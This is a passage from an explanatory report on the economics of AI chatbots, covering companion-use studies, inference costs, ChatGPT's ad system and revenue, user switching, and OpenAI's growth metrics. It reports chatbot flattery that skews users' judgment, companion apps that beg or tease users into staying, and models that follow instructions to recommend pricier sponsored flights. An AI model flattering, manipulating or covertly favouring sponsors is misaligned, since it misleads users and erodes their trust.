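Results also depend on what chatbot use is compared with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games daily for 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

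This trial randomized whether people used a chatbot at all, so it addresses the question that the OpenAI and MIT trial left open. But with only about 90 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The participants also had not sought out a companion. The result argues against assuming that anyone who tries a companion app will get hooked, but it shows little about people who have already spent a year with one.

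*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their later well-being. But people who began as intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were still intensive users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was small: one standard deviation more use at the start was associated with 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being a year later.

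Time spent with other people seemed to account for most of the link. Heavier users saw others in person less, and people who saw others less had lower well-being. Chatbots may crowd out friends, or people who have lost touch with friends may turn to chatbots. The results fit both explanations because the second survey measured current use, in-person contact and later well-being at the same time. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

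A user can be less lonely and more dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported relatively little loneliness but more problematic use. A survey that measured only loneliness would count these users as successes, but whether they are depends partly on what happens when the app changes or shuts down.

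### How the evidence compares with that on feeds

So far, the average effects of ordinary chatbot use on well-being look small or undetectable, much like those of feeds, but the research on feeds is much further along. The trial in which people quit Facebook and Instagram had about 35,000 participants. A simple two-group comparison needs more than 4,000 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. None of the chatbot trials is nearly that large. Their null results make a large average harm over a few weeks less likely, but they can't show that chatbots are safer than feeds.

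Effects on judgment look larger. Judging from the margins of error, supportive replies in the live chat made people feel more in the right by about 0.6 standard deviations and less willing to make amends by about 0.3. Reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking made people feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. Both studies measured reactions almost immediately. The Twitter study compared a real ranking with a chronological feed, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with opposite instructions, so the gap between an ordinary chatbot and a more candid one is probably smaller than the one they found.

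Emotional dependence on chatbots seems to be concentrated in a small group. In a hypothetical case where chatting made 5% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, average loneliness would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations, too little for any trial so far to detect. Trials on social media feeds gave mixed evidence on whether people who are already struggling gain more from cutting back. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery, by contrast, affected people of many personalities and levels of experience with AI, so protecting only the most vulnerable users would miss much of its effect.

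Teenagers are again mostly missing from the experiments. Participants' average age was 38 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and 42 to 46 in the experiments on goodbyes. Yet about three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a national survey that Zhang and colleagues cite.

The third comparison is whether a product's measured appeal rises along with the harm. For feeds it does to some extent, since hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by about 9%. For chatbots it depends on the behavior. Begging and grabbing extend a conversation but make people want to quit the app, so a company that tracked its return rate over several months might well drop them. Hints keep people longest without making them keener to quit, although people recognize them as manipulative. Flattery increases a chatbot's appeal, since people rate flattering replies as better and say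 they would come back for more.

People can also grow more attached to a chatbot while liking it less, as they did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company that relied on return visits might miss this problem, though it might notice it in satisfaction ratings.

Cheng and colleagues measured how a chatbot's flattery affects people's judgment, but only asked them whether they would return. OpenAI saw return visits rise in its tests of the flattering April 2025 update, but has not reported how the update affected users' judgment. A trial that gave people either a flattering or a candid chatbot for several months could record both how often they came back and whether they were still on speaking terms with their friends.

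## What each extra message costs and earns

How much a company gains from extra use depends on what that use costs and who pays for it. Another minute on a social media feed costs the platform almost nothing, while every chatbot reply takes a noticeable amount of computing. Subscribers, businesses that pay by usage, or advertisers can cover that cost, and each source of revenue gives the company a different reason to want more messages.

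### The cost of a reply

X shows 35 posts at a time, which may keep a user busy for ten minutes, and choosing them takes little computation. Streaming video also uses bandwidth, but larger expenses, such as pay for engineers and moderators, don't change when one user stays a minute longer.

A chatbot has to compute every new reply. The computing cost of producing one reply from a trained model is called its inference cost. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network runs once for each token, so a reply of nearly 400 words takes about 500 runs. The model also has to process the conversation so far, so later replies in a long chat tend to cost more than early ones.

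OpenAI does not publish this cost, but other figures give a rough upper limit. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 at a little over $9 billion. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, or about 940 billion a year. If OpenAI had spent all of that money answering them, each reply would have cost about one cent. The average was probably well below that, because the bill also covered training new models and serving business customers.

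Prices for developers show the trend. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output from GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for the much more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. At those prices, writing a 500-token reply fell from 3 cents to half a cent. (A price includes a profit margin, so the cost to OpenAI was presumably lower.)

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offset some of this saving. If GPT-5 writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before the same 500-token reply, the price rises from half a cent to 5.5 cents. Long programming tasks can use far more tokens. According to the venture firm Contrary Research, some users of coding tools have run up more than $35,000 of usage in a month on a $200 subscription.

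### Subscriptions and usage charges

On a flat subscription, each extra message adds cost but no revenue, though most subscribers would have to send a great many messages before they became unprofitable. Suppose each reply costs $0.002, an invented figure that the examples below also use. A subscriber paying $20 a month would become unprofitable only after 10,000 replies, or about 330 a day. With reasoning replies at 5.5 cents each, the limit would be about 12 a day.

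Extra use can also stop people from canceling. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 10 months and pays $200. Suppose the company gets people to send another 100 messages a month, and the habit lowers cancellations to 9%. The average subscriber then stays about 11 months and pays $222. The extra messages cost about $2 over that time, so the company gains $20. If all the extra messages got reasoning replies, they would cost about $61, which is more than the $22 in added revenue, and the company would do better to discourage them.

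A subscription company has a reason to avoid long, expensive conversations, but it has a stronger reason to encourage habits that cost little to serve and keep people paying. This qualifies the argument that subscriptions reward short, efficient sessions.

Usage pricing rewards extra use more directly. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay for each token, so OpenAI earns more when a model writes a longer answer or takes more steps, provided the price exceeds the cost. Padding answers would be riskier with these customers than with consumers, because a business sees the bill and can compare it with the work done. According to the research firm Sacra, business customers supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, though some pay per employee rather than per token.

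### What an ad earns per reply

For a chatbot that runs on advertising, the sum is:

profit per reply = share of replies with an ad × price per ad − cost of the reply

Advertisers often pay by the thousand views. If one reply in ten carries an ad and each reply costs $0.002, the result depends on the price:

| Price per thousand views | Ad revenue per reply | Profit per reply |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.006 | $0.004 |
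| $25 | $0.0025 | $0.0005 |
| $10 | $0.001 | −$0.001 |

The break-even price is $20. At $60, the company profits from every additional message. At $10, it loses money on the average message and would prefer that people ask fewer questions, unless the extra questions attract advertisers.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, OpenAI charged advertisers $60 per thousand views in February 2026, and within ten weeks the price had fallen as low as $25. An advertising partner was offering $15 by late March. Even $25 is high for online advertising. PPC Land cites averages of $4.82 on Facebook, $7.63 on Instagram and $10.33 for Google's display ads.

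One ad in ten replies is also close to what people see. About a month after the launch, a test of 500 questions found ads on roughly one in five, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up*, but it covered only questions that opened a new conversation. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the marketing software company Evertune reviewed more than 400,000 responses in June and found ads on about 13%. The share ranged from 6.7% for questions about games to 17.8% for home and garden, so an advertising business gains more from a question about furniture than from another hour of role play.

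Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported that OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still processing a prompt. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows one beside an image that the chatbot is generating. This format can bring in some money from slow replies, which used to be purely an expense.

### How ChatGPT came to carry ads

Sam Altman used to call advertising a "last resort" and said combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling" to him. He later became more open to earning money from free users. In an interview that SemiAnalysis quotes, he suggested taking a flat cut of sales when someone clicked on a product that ChatGPT would have shown anyway. A flat cut would give the company no reason to favor one seller's product over another's at the same price.

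Most ChatGPT users were not paying for it. In October 2025, it had 800 million weekly users and a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers, or about 4%. OpenAI expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026.

OpenAI set out its advertising rules on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. They included the promises about labels and answers that Hitzig doubts will last, and a commitment to always offer some way to avoid ads. Under the heading "Long-term value", OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

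OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began on February 9 for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Free users could turn off the ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI thus treats ads as payment for the computing that free messages use.

Target, Ford and other early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000. As the price per view fell, OpenAI began charging by the click, with bids of $3 to $5. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (May 2026) also introduced tools for tracking what people did after clicking and a website where small businesses could buy ads themselves. At $3 per click, an ad earns $15 per thousand views if 0.5% of viewers click and $30 if 1% do.

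Sales then grew quickly. The figures below come from The Next Web, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

| When | Annualized ad revenue | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Within two months of launch | $100 million | Several hundred advertisers |
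| August 31 | $1 billion | Tens of thousands of advertisers, over 40 countries |
| October 21 | Not given | Over 100,000 advertisers to date, 89 countries |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | Not given |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | Not given |

An annualized run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so the last figure means that OpenAI was taking in about $8 million a day. That was during one of the busiest shopping periods of the year, and the rate may fall in January. If the rate rose steadily between these dates and stays at $3 billion through December, OpenAI will collect roughly $0.9 billion from ads in 2026, compared with the $2.5 billion it had projected.

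Either amount is small beside the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI expects this year. Facebook got nearly all its money from advertisers. OpenAI doesn't yet depend on them in that way, but it plans to. The Next Web reports that the company projects $100 billion a year from ads by 2030.

### How the software picks an ad

ChatGPT's ad system works much like a feed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps. Software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers to find ads that might fit. A language model then uses the chat to select candidates. Further checks assess each ad's relevance and likely engagement, apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates. An auction decides which ad wins and what it costs. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

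OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and charge the winner just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose someone asks how to store a bicycle in a small apartment. A furniture chain bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2.0, and a maker of wall hooks bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. The hook maker wins and pays $2.50 a click, because 2.50 × 0.8 equals the chain's 2.0.

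All of this runs on models and code separate from the system that writes the answers. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) presents a research system in which advertisers' bids instead change the text of the answer itself, so a question about workouts might produce a reply that recommends the winning bidder's dumbbells.

A company could favor a sponsor in a simpler way, by instructing the model to do so. Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models to favor sponsored flights, and most recommended one that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines that study. In its tests, the most effective short request from a user cut sponsored recommendations to one forty-seventh of their usual rate in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But someone who doesn't know about the instruction has little reason to make that request. The experiments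 suggest that most models would follow such an instruction, but they are not evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT one.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These let people who click an ad start a conversation with the business's own chatbot. ChatGPT's answers stay separate, but the person is chatting with an advertisement, and the sponsor has an incentive to prolong the chat until it ends in a sale.

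### ChatGPT's ad revenue beside Meta's

ChatGPT earns $3 billion a year from ads and has 1.2 billion weekly users, which comes to about $2.50 per user. For 2024, Meta reported about $160 billion in ad revenue and 3.35 billion daily users across its apps, or about $48 per user, nearly twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because daily users are more valuable than people who come once a week, and many ChatGPT users pay for plans without ads or live where ads have only just launched.

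The gap comes from the number of ads, not their price. At $4.82 per thousand views, Meta would have to show someone about 10,000 ads a year, or 27 a day, to earn $48. At $25, OpenAI would need to show only 100 a year, or about two a week, to earn $2.50. To close such a gap, a company can raise its prices, put ads on more replies or get people to ask more questions. OpenAI's prices per view have so far fallen.

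John Battelle, who wrote a 2005 book about Google's rise, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat it, but he writes in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that the situation is not really the same. One difference is the cost of serving users. If messages have grown in line with users since mid-2025, ChatGPT now handles at least 1.4 trillion a year, and $3 billion in ad revenue comes to about $0.002 per message. That equals the invented cost used above, so ads may now roughly pay for short replies, but they would cover only a small fraction of the cost of reasoning replies at 5.5 cents each.

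A Plus subscriber still brings in far more than a user who only sees ads. The subscriber pays $240 a year, about as much as OpenAI earns from ads across 96 average users. If OpenAI persuaded 1% of its weekly users to start paying for Plus, it would gain almost as much as its entire advertising business earns at the December rate. This gives it a strong reason to keep free users coming back even when their messages lose money, and it had the same reason before it sold ads.

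### What rivals have chosen

Anthropic's refusal to run ads in Claude has become part of its marketing. The company bought Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, and Claude's daily users rose by 11%. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" and that OpenAI had to reach billions of people who can't afford a subscription. He has a point about access, but Anthropic still has a reason to make using Claude a habit, because it sells subscriptions.

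Perplexity, an AI search company, tested sponsored follow-up questions in 2024 and 2025, then gave up advertising because it feared losing users' trust. The format would have earned the company money from prompts that keep a conversation going, combining two things critics dislike.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the companies' official positions as of May 2026. Google runs ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries within them. Meta had disclosed no paid placements inside chats with its assistant, but it may use what people tell the assistant to choose posts and ads on its other platforms. Meta can therefore earn money from a conversation that contains no ads, because the conversation helps it sell the 27 or so ads the user sees elsewhere that day. Elon Musk, the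 founder of xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok, a kind of influence on answers that OpenAI's rules forbid.

### Whether the pledge on time spent means much

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's rules. Anyone with a free account can see whether ads are labeled and appear below the answer. To test whether ads influence the answers, researchers could ask the same thousand shopping questions from accounts with and without ads. If ChatGPT recommended an advertiser in 14% of answers on accounts with ads and 10% on accounts without them, the difference would probably not be due to chance. But if advertising had shaped the training of a model that both groups use, both sets of answers would be biased and the test would show no difference.

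Separate code for ads keeps an advertiser's bid from directly changing an answer, but managers could still consider ad revenue when they decide which version of ChatGPT to release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) calls for regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who align the models. To detect this influence, the audits would have to cover release decisions as well as code.

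The pledge not to optimize for time spent is harder still to check, because it concerns how OpenAI chooses between versions. An auditor would need to see the results of its A/B tests and which version won, and the January rules don't provide for that. Before it had any ads, OpenAI had already said that it judged ChatGPT by whether people solved their problem and not by how long they stayed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT’s Goal*. The February announcement left out the sentence about time, but it said the test put the January principles into practice, so OpenAI probably wasn't withdrawing the pledge.

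OpenAI could keep the pledge to the letter and still pursue more daily users, a goal it had in October 2025. Someone who visits on 10 days a month for 10 minutes spends 100 minutes with ChatGPT. If OpenAI gets that person to visit on 12 days for eight minutes each, the total falls to 96 minutes while active days rise by a fifth. The two measures also moved by different amounts in Chai's experiments, where avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention far more than it lengthened conversations.

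Frequent visits also suit OpenAI's ad business better than long ones. If the man whose friend canceled sends 40 messages at midnight, the replies cost OpenAI about 8 cents, and its rules bar ads from conversations about mental health. But if he comes back on Thursday to ask about running shoes and clicks on an ad that earns OpenAI $3, that click pays for 1,500 replies. OpenAI can afford many unprofitable conversations if they lead him to ask ChatGPT when he wants to buy something.

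So for now, the pledge mostly forbids something OpenAI has little financial reason to do. If inference became much cheaper or ads spread to many more replies, long conversations would cover their own costs. Hitzig's worry that OpenAI will eventually override its own rules would then be easier to judge, because keeping the pledge would cost the company money.

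## Whether users can leave and whether competition helps

People can leave a chatbot that begins to flatter or manipulate them more easily than they can leave a social network. Social networks have strong network effects, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as more people use them, so users who left had to leave their friends behind. A chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one, so competition ought to protect its users better. How much it protects them depends on what rivals compete over. People often choose the more flattering of two replies, so rivals may compete by flattering them.

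### Why people stay on networks they would like to see disappear

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The researchers said they would carry out some of the choices with real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

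The students first considered leaving alone. They then considered leaving after the researchers had offered to pay all participating students at their university to leave too. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and having all participating students, including themselves, leave.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if other students had offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
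| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

These answers are consistent if being the only one left out is worse than using the app. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth $0 to a student. By the averages in the table, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and staying off it while others use it is worth −$79. The student is $55 better off using TikTok, but would be another $24 better off if it didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users why they stayed, fear of missing out was the most common reason.

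When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, people on average wanted everyone to keep them, so the students did not simply dislike phone apps or technology companies.

The exact percentages are less certain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study. The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app, which is a larger change than four weeks without it at one university.

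Even so, the results weaken a common defense of social media, that people must want a product they use every day. A student's use of Instagram shows that they prefer it to being left out, which is a weak kind of consent. Closing Instagram might not respect users' wishes either, since 54% of its users in the experiment did not want everyone to leave. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because a chronological feed could trap people in the same way.

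### What holds a chatbot user

A person's choice of chatbot depends little on which one their friends use. If a student's classmates all moved from ChatGPT to Claude, the answers the student got from ChatGPT would be no worse. Going without any chatbot might put the student at a disadvantage if classmates finish their essays faster with one, but that is a reason to use some chatbot, not to stay with a particular company.

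A large company can also learn from its users' conversations and ratings, so more users can mean a better model, which is an indirect network effect. But people who leave don't lose anything they have personally built up, and the advantage has not kept smaller companies out. Claude had 1.4% of visits to the leading chatbots' websites in February 2025 and has since become the third largest.

Default placement can matter more. Google can put Gemini in front of people through Android phones, its search app and its office software, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and its Edge browser. In *State of AI 2026*, Huang (2026) of the analytics firm Sensor Tower attributes part of Gemini's growth to Google's reach. But a default mostly saves effort, and anyone who dislikes it can open another app in seconds.

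Saved memory is harder to replace. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. As memory improves, users lose more by leaving. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says OpenAI's score rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 for factual recall, and from 55.3% to 71.3% for following users' preferences. Android Authority considers memory and chat history a reason people stay with one chatbot. Still, a new chatbot can answer most questions without either, and a user can retype the important facts, such as a nut allergy.

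Users who switch to another chatbot lose a personality they may have grown fond of. The complaints that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor suggest that this loss matters to some people, and it probably matters most on companion apps, where the character is the product. But users who stay can lose the personality too, because the company can change it.

Shared features could give chatbots some of the network effects they lack. If five housemates plan their meals and bills in one group chat with a chatbot, a housemate who prefers a rival has to persuade the other four to switch. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies can profit from making life worse for non-users. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so marks out people who don't own one. A chatbot company that wanted to make leaving harder could build more of its product around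 groups.

### Moving memory to a rival

Chatbot companies have made it easier to bring memories in from a competitor. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how users can paste a prepared request into their old chatbot for a list of everything it has stored about them, then copy that list into Claude. The same method works in the other direction.

*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes a similar tool that Google introduced in March 2026. Users can also upload a file of their whole chat history from another service to Gemini, then search and continue old conversations. OpenAI lets people import projects and conversations from rival agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, into ChatGPT Work and its programming tool Codex, according to *ChatGPT Work et Codex permettent désormais aux utilisateurs d'importer des projets*.

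These tools make switching easier but have gaps. The list of memories comes from the chatbot the user is leaving, so the company losing the customer influences how complete the list is. Anthropic warns that imports are experimental and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Someone who mostly used ChatGPT as a confidant could therefore lose much of what made it feel familiar. Google's tool excluded business accounts and users under 18, and at launch it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

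European law gives people a right to have companies send their data directly to another service. But *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative, reports that such transfers mostly remain unfinished. The initiative, which promotes moving personal data between services, doubts that technical difficulty is the reason. It has published a shared format for conversation histories, and worries that companies will go back to using people's data to keep them from leaving.

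Easy transfers also carry risks. A full chat history may contain years of medical and romantic confessions, and importing it gives a second company a copy. Importing it can also carry over the old chatbot's mistakes. If the man whose friend canceled imports a note that the friendship is one-sided, the new chatbot starts with that assumption. A user profile can also make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't, so he might get better advice from a chatbot that has no information about him.

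### Whether people do switch

ChatGPT's share of the market has fallen a long way. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's report based on estimates by the web analytics company Similarweb, gives these shares of visits to seven chatbots' websites:

| Chatbot | Feb. 2025 | Oct. 2025 | Apr. 2026 | Oct. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
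| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Grok, Perplexity and Copilot | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

The figures leave out mobile apps, companion services such as Character.AI, and Meta's assistant inside its own apps. Sensor Tower, which counts people across apps and websites, estimates that ChatGPT had 46.4% of users in May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3% (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

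However, a falling share doesn't mean that people left. Between October 2025 and October 2026, monthly visits to ChatGPT's website fell only from 6.17 billion to 6.05 billion, while Gemini and Claude together gained about 2.5 billion, so most of their growth must have come from new users or extra use. We also can't tell from the totals how many people left ChatGPT and were replaced by others.

Better evidence of switching comes from March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined a partnership with it. Huang reports that in the week of March 9, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at roughly three times the usual rate, and many appeared to move to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. Its monthly web visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and did not fall afterward. Many people can evidently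 leave a chatbot within days when they object to something its maker has done. But they were reacting to news about the company, and most had probably noticed no change in ChatGPT's answers.

Most people who use AI apps use only one, but about 20% use at least two, according to *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), a summary of data from the analytics firm Apptopia. Tom Grant, Apptopia's vice president of research, thinks the market could come to resemble streaming, with several large services that each suit different purposes. People who use two chatbots can ask both the same question, which makes it easier to notice if one always takes the user's side and the other doesn't.

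### What rivals compete to offer

The hopeful view is that easy exit discourages manipulation, because a company has more to fear from annoying users who can go elsewhere. In *AI & Data Portability*, DTI argues that when users can move their data, companies compete on quality instead of lock-in. Several earlier findings fit this view. Companion apps that begged users to stay made them keener to quit, OpenAI quickly reduced ChatGPT's teasers, and Perplexity gave up advertising to keep users' trust.

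The opposite view is that competition makes a chatbot company give people whatever they choose in a quick comparison. Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, uses such comparisons. If its voters favor agreeable replies by 8.6 percentage points, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, and the other comparisons split evenly, the agreeable reply wins 54.3% of the time. Sites like this turn votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 54.3% win rate equals a lead of about 30 rating points. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, where the gap was 23.4 percentage points, the win rate would be 61.7% and the lead about 83 rating points.

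No model would gain 83 points overall from flattery, since most votes concern other subjects. But companies that advertise their position in such rankings have a reason to make replies more agreeable, and that reason gets stronger as the leading models become more alike in other ways. OpenAI faced a similar temptation in October 2025, when rivals were gaining on ChatGPT and some users disliked the safer GPT-5.

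Economic models of attention describe the same pressure on feeds. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) simulates a feed whose users give too much weight to immediate pleasure. Ranking posts by each user's affinity for them produced the most views, while ranking them by quality gave people better posts on average. Feeds that didn't optimize for engagement could lose moderately impatient users sooner, but the order of posts made no difference when users were extremely impatient. The model has only one platform. A rival would give users who left early somewhere to go, which would probably put more pressure on a platform that ranked by quality to change.

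A company whose users can't easily leave can be candid with them even if candor is unpopular, but it can also exploit them. Strong competition makes both harder to sustain, because a company loses users over anything they dislike, including honest criticism, and gains them through anything they enjoy, including flattery.

### When users can recognize the harm

Competition therefore protects users only against harms they can recognize. In the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, many students knew they would be happier without TikTok but couldn't get everyone else to leave too. A chatbot user can leave alone but may not know there is a reason to.

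A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many users would have to notice flattery for a candid chatbot to win most of the market. Suppose two chatbots are identical except that one flatters people. Users who don't notice choose the flattering one 61.7% of the time, as Chatbot Arena's voters did when users were wrong about morals or relationships. Users who notice always choose the candid one. The candid chatbot then wins more than half the market once about 19% of users notice. If half of those who notice don't mind the flattery and choose like those who don't notice, the threshold doubles to about 38%. Real users would also have to care enough to give up their saved memories, which would raise the threshold further.

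Many people would surely notice some problems with a chatbot. Teasers that promise a secret but never reveal it become irritating by the third time, and ads are visible if companies label them. An answer that quietly favors a sponsor is harder to spot, because the user would have to know what the chatbot would otherwise have recommended.

A chatbot's flattery can please individual users and still be obvious to the public. Users who tested OpenAI's April 2025 update liked it, perhaps because each saw only their own conversations, where the praise may have seemed deserved. After OpenAI released the update, people could share and compare its most absurd replies.

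Users have less to share about bad personal advice because they may not recognize it as bad. Someone who stops speaking to a friend after a chatbot sides with them against that friend may remember the chatbot as understanding. A more candid rival chatbot might have saved the friendship, but the user can't know that and so has no reason to switch.

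## The people and growth methods that moved to AI companies

Users won't leave a chatbot because of flattery they don't notice, so whether it flatters them depends a good deal on what the company's staff choose to measure and release. In 2025, about a fifth of OpenAI's employees had previously worked for Meta, and some of their colleagues worried that OpenAI was becoming too much like Meta. Many of OpenAI's methods for gaining and keeping users come from consumer internet companies, but it adopted some of the most important ones before its best-known hires from Meta arrived.

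### Growth methods

Consumer internet companies usually start by counting active users. A daily active user is someone who uses the product at least once on a given day, and a weekly active user is someone who uses it at least once in a given week. If an app has 100 weekly users and an average of 40 daily users, its weekly users open it on 2.8 days a week on average.

An app's total number of users can look healthy even if nobody stays. An app that gains 100,000 users a week and loses each of them after four weeks has a steady 400,000 users, but only while newcomers keep arriving. To spot this, analysts draw cohort retention curves. They group people by when they joined and plot the share of each group still active after, for example, one, four and 12 weeks. For this app, the curve would fall to zero. If it leveled off at 20%, about a fifth of newcomers would have become regular users.

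A growth team tries to raise these figures across the whole product. Facebook's early growth team tried to get each new user to seven friends within ten days, because people who reached that number tended to stay. Notifications bring back people who have stopped visiting, for example by telling them that a friend has posted a photo. A chatbot has no friends' news to report, but it can prepare its own updates. OpenAI's Pulse, released in September 2025, does research overnight and offers the user the results in the morning.

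Companies choose among such tactics with A/B tests. In *Statsig raises $100 million at $1.1 billion valuation* (Weiss and Garfinkle, 2025), Vijaye Raji, who worked at Facebook for a decade, describes how it would test whether a small change to the look of its timeline made some users more engaged before releasing it to billions. Raji left in 2021 to found Statsig, which set out to rebuild Facebook's internal testing tools for other companies. According to Statsig (2025), few companies outside big tech had first-rate tools of this kind before then. Companies can now buy Facebook's way of testing without hiring anyone from Facebook, and Statsig also sells AI companies a way to control which customers get which model or prompt.

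### How OpenAI began to count its users

When Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, the company judged its work mainly by whether demonstrations such as the image generator DALL-E impressed people. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial and that colleagues asked, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" Two years later, OpenAI decided to release HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, partly on the basis of users' return rate.

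OpenAI has since bought the measurement company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not name it, but it may be Statsig. OpenAI was already a Statsig customer when it announced that purchase in September 2025, and *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (OpenAI, 2025) credits the platform with a "central role in how we ship and learn quickly." But Statsig mainly sells testing tools, and neither account confirms that it is the measurement company. OpenAI paid $1.1 billion in stock for Statsig and its 150 employees, according to *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025).

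Kevin Weil, a former Meta executive, became OpenAI's chief product officer in 2024 and soon wrote a long memo about his goals. He wanted ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users and pass the "toothbrush test", a phrase Google co-founder Larry Page coined for products people use every day. The Information described the memo in an October 2025 article that Parekh (2025) quotes at length in *AI*. A former employee said that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought aiming directly at user numbers was the wrong strategy and that the company should try to build a good product that would attract users.

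Weil and Murati could have tracked the same figures and usually agreed about them. They would have disagreed about a change that raised usage without making ChatGPT better, because it would have advanced only Weil's goal.

In his October 2025 message to staff about the safer version of ChatGPT, Turley also declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

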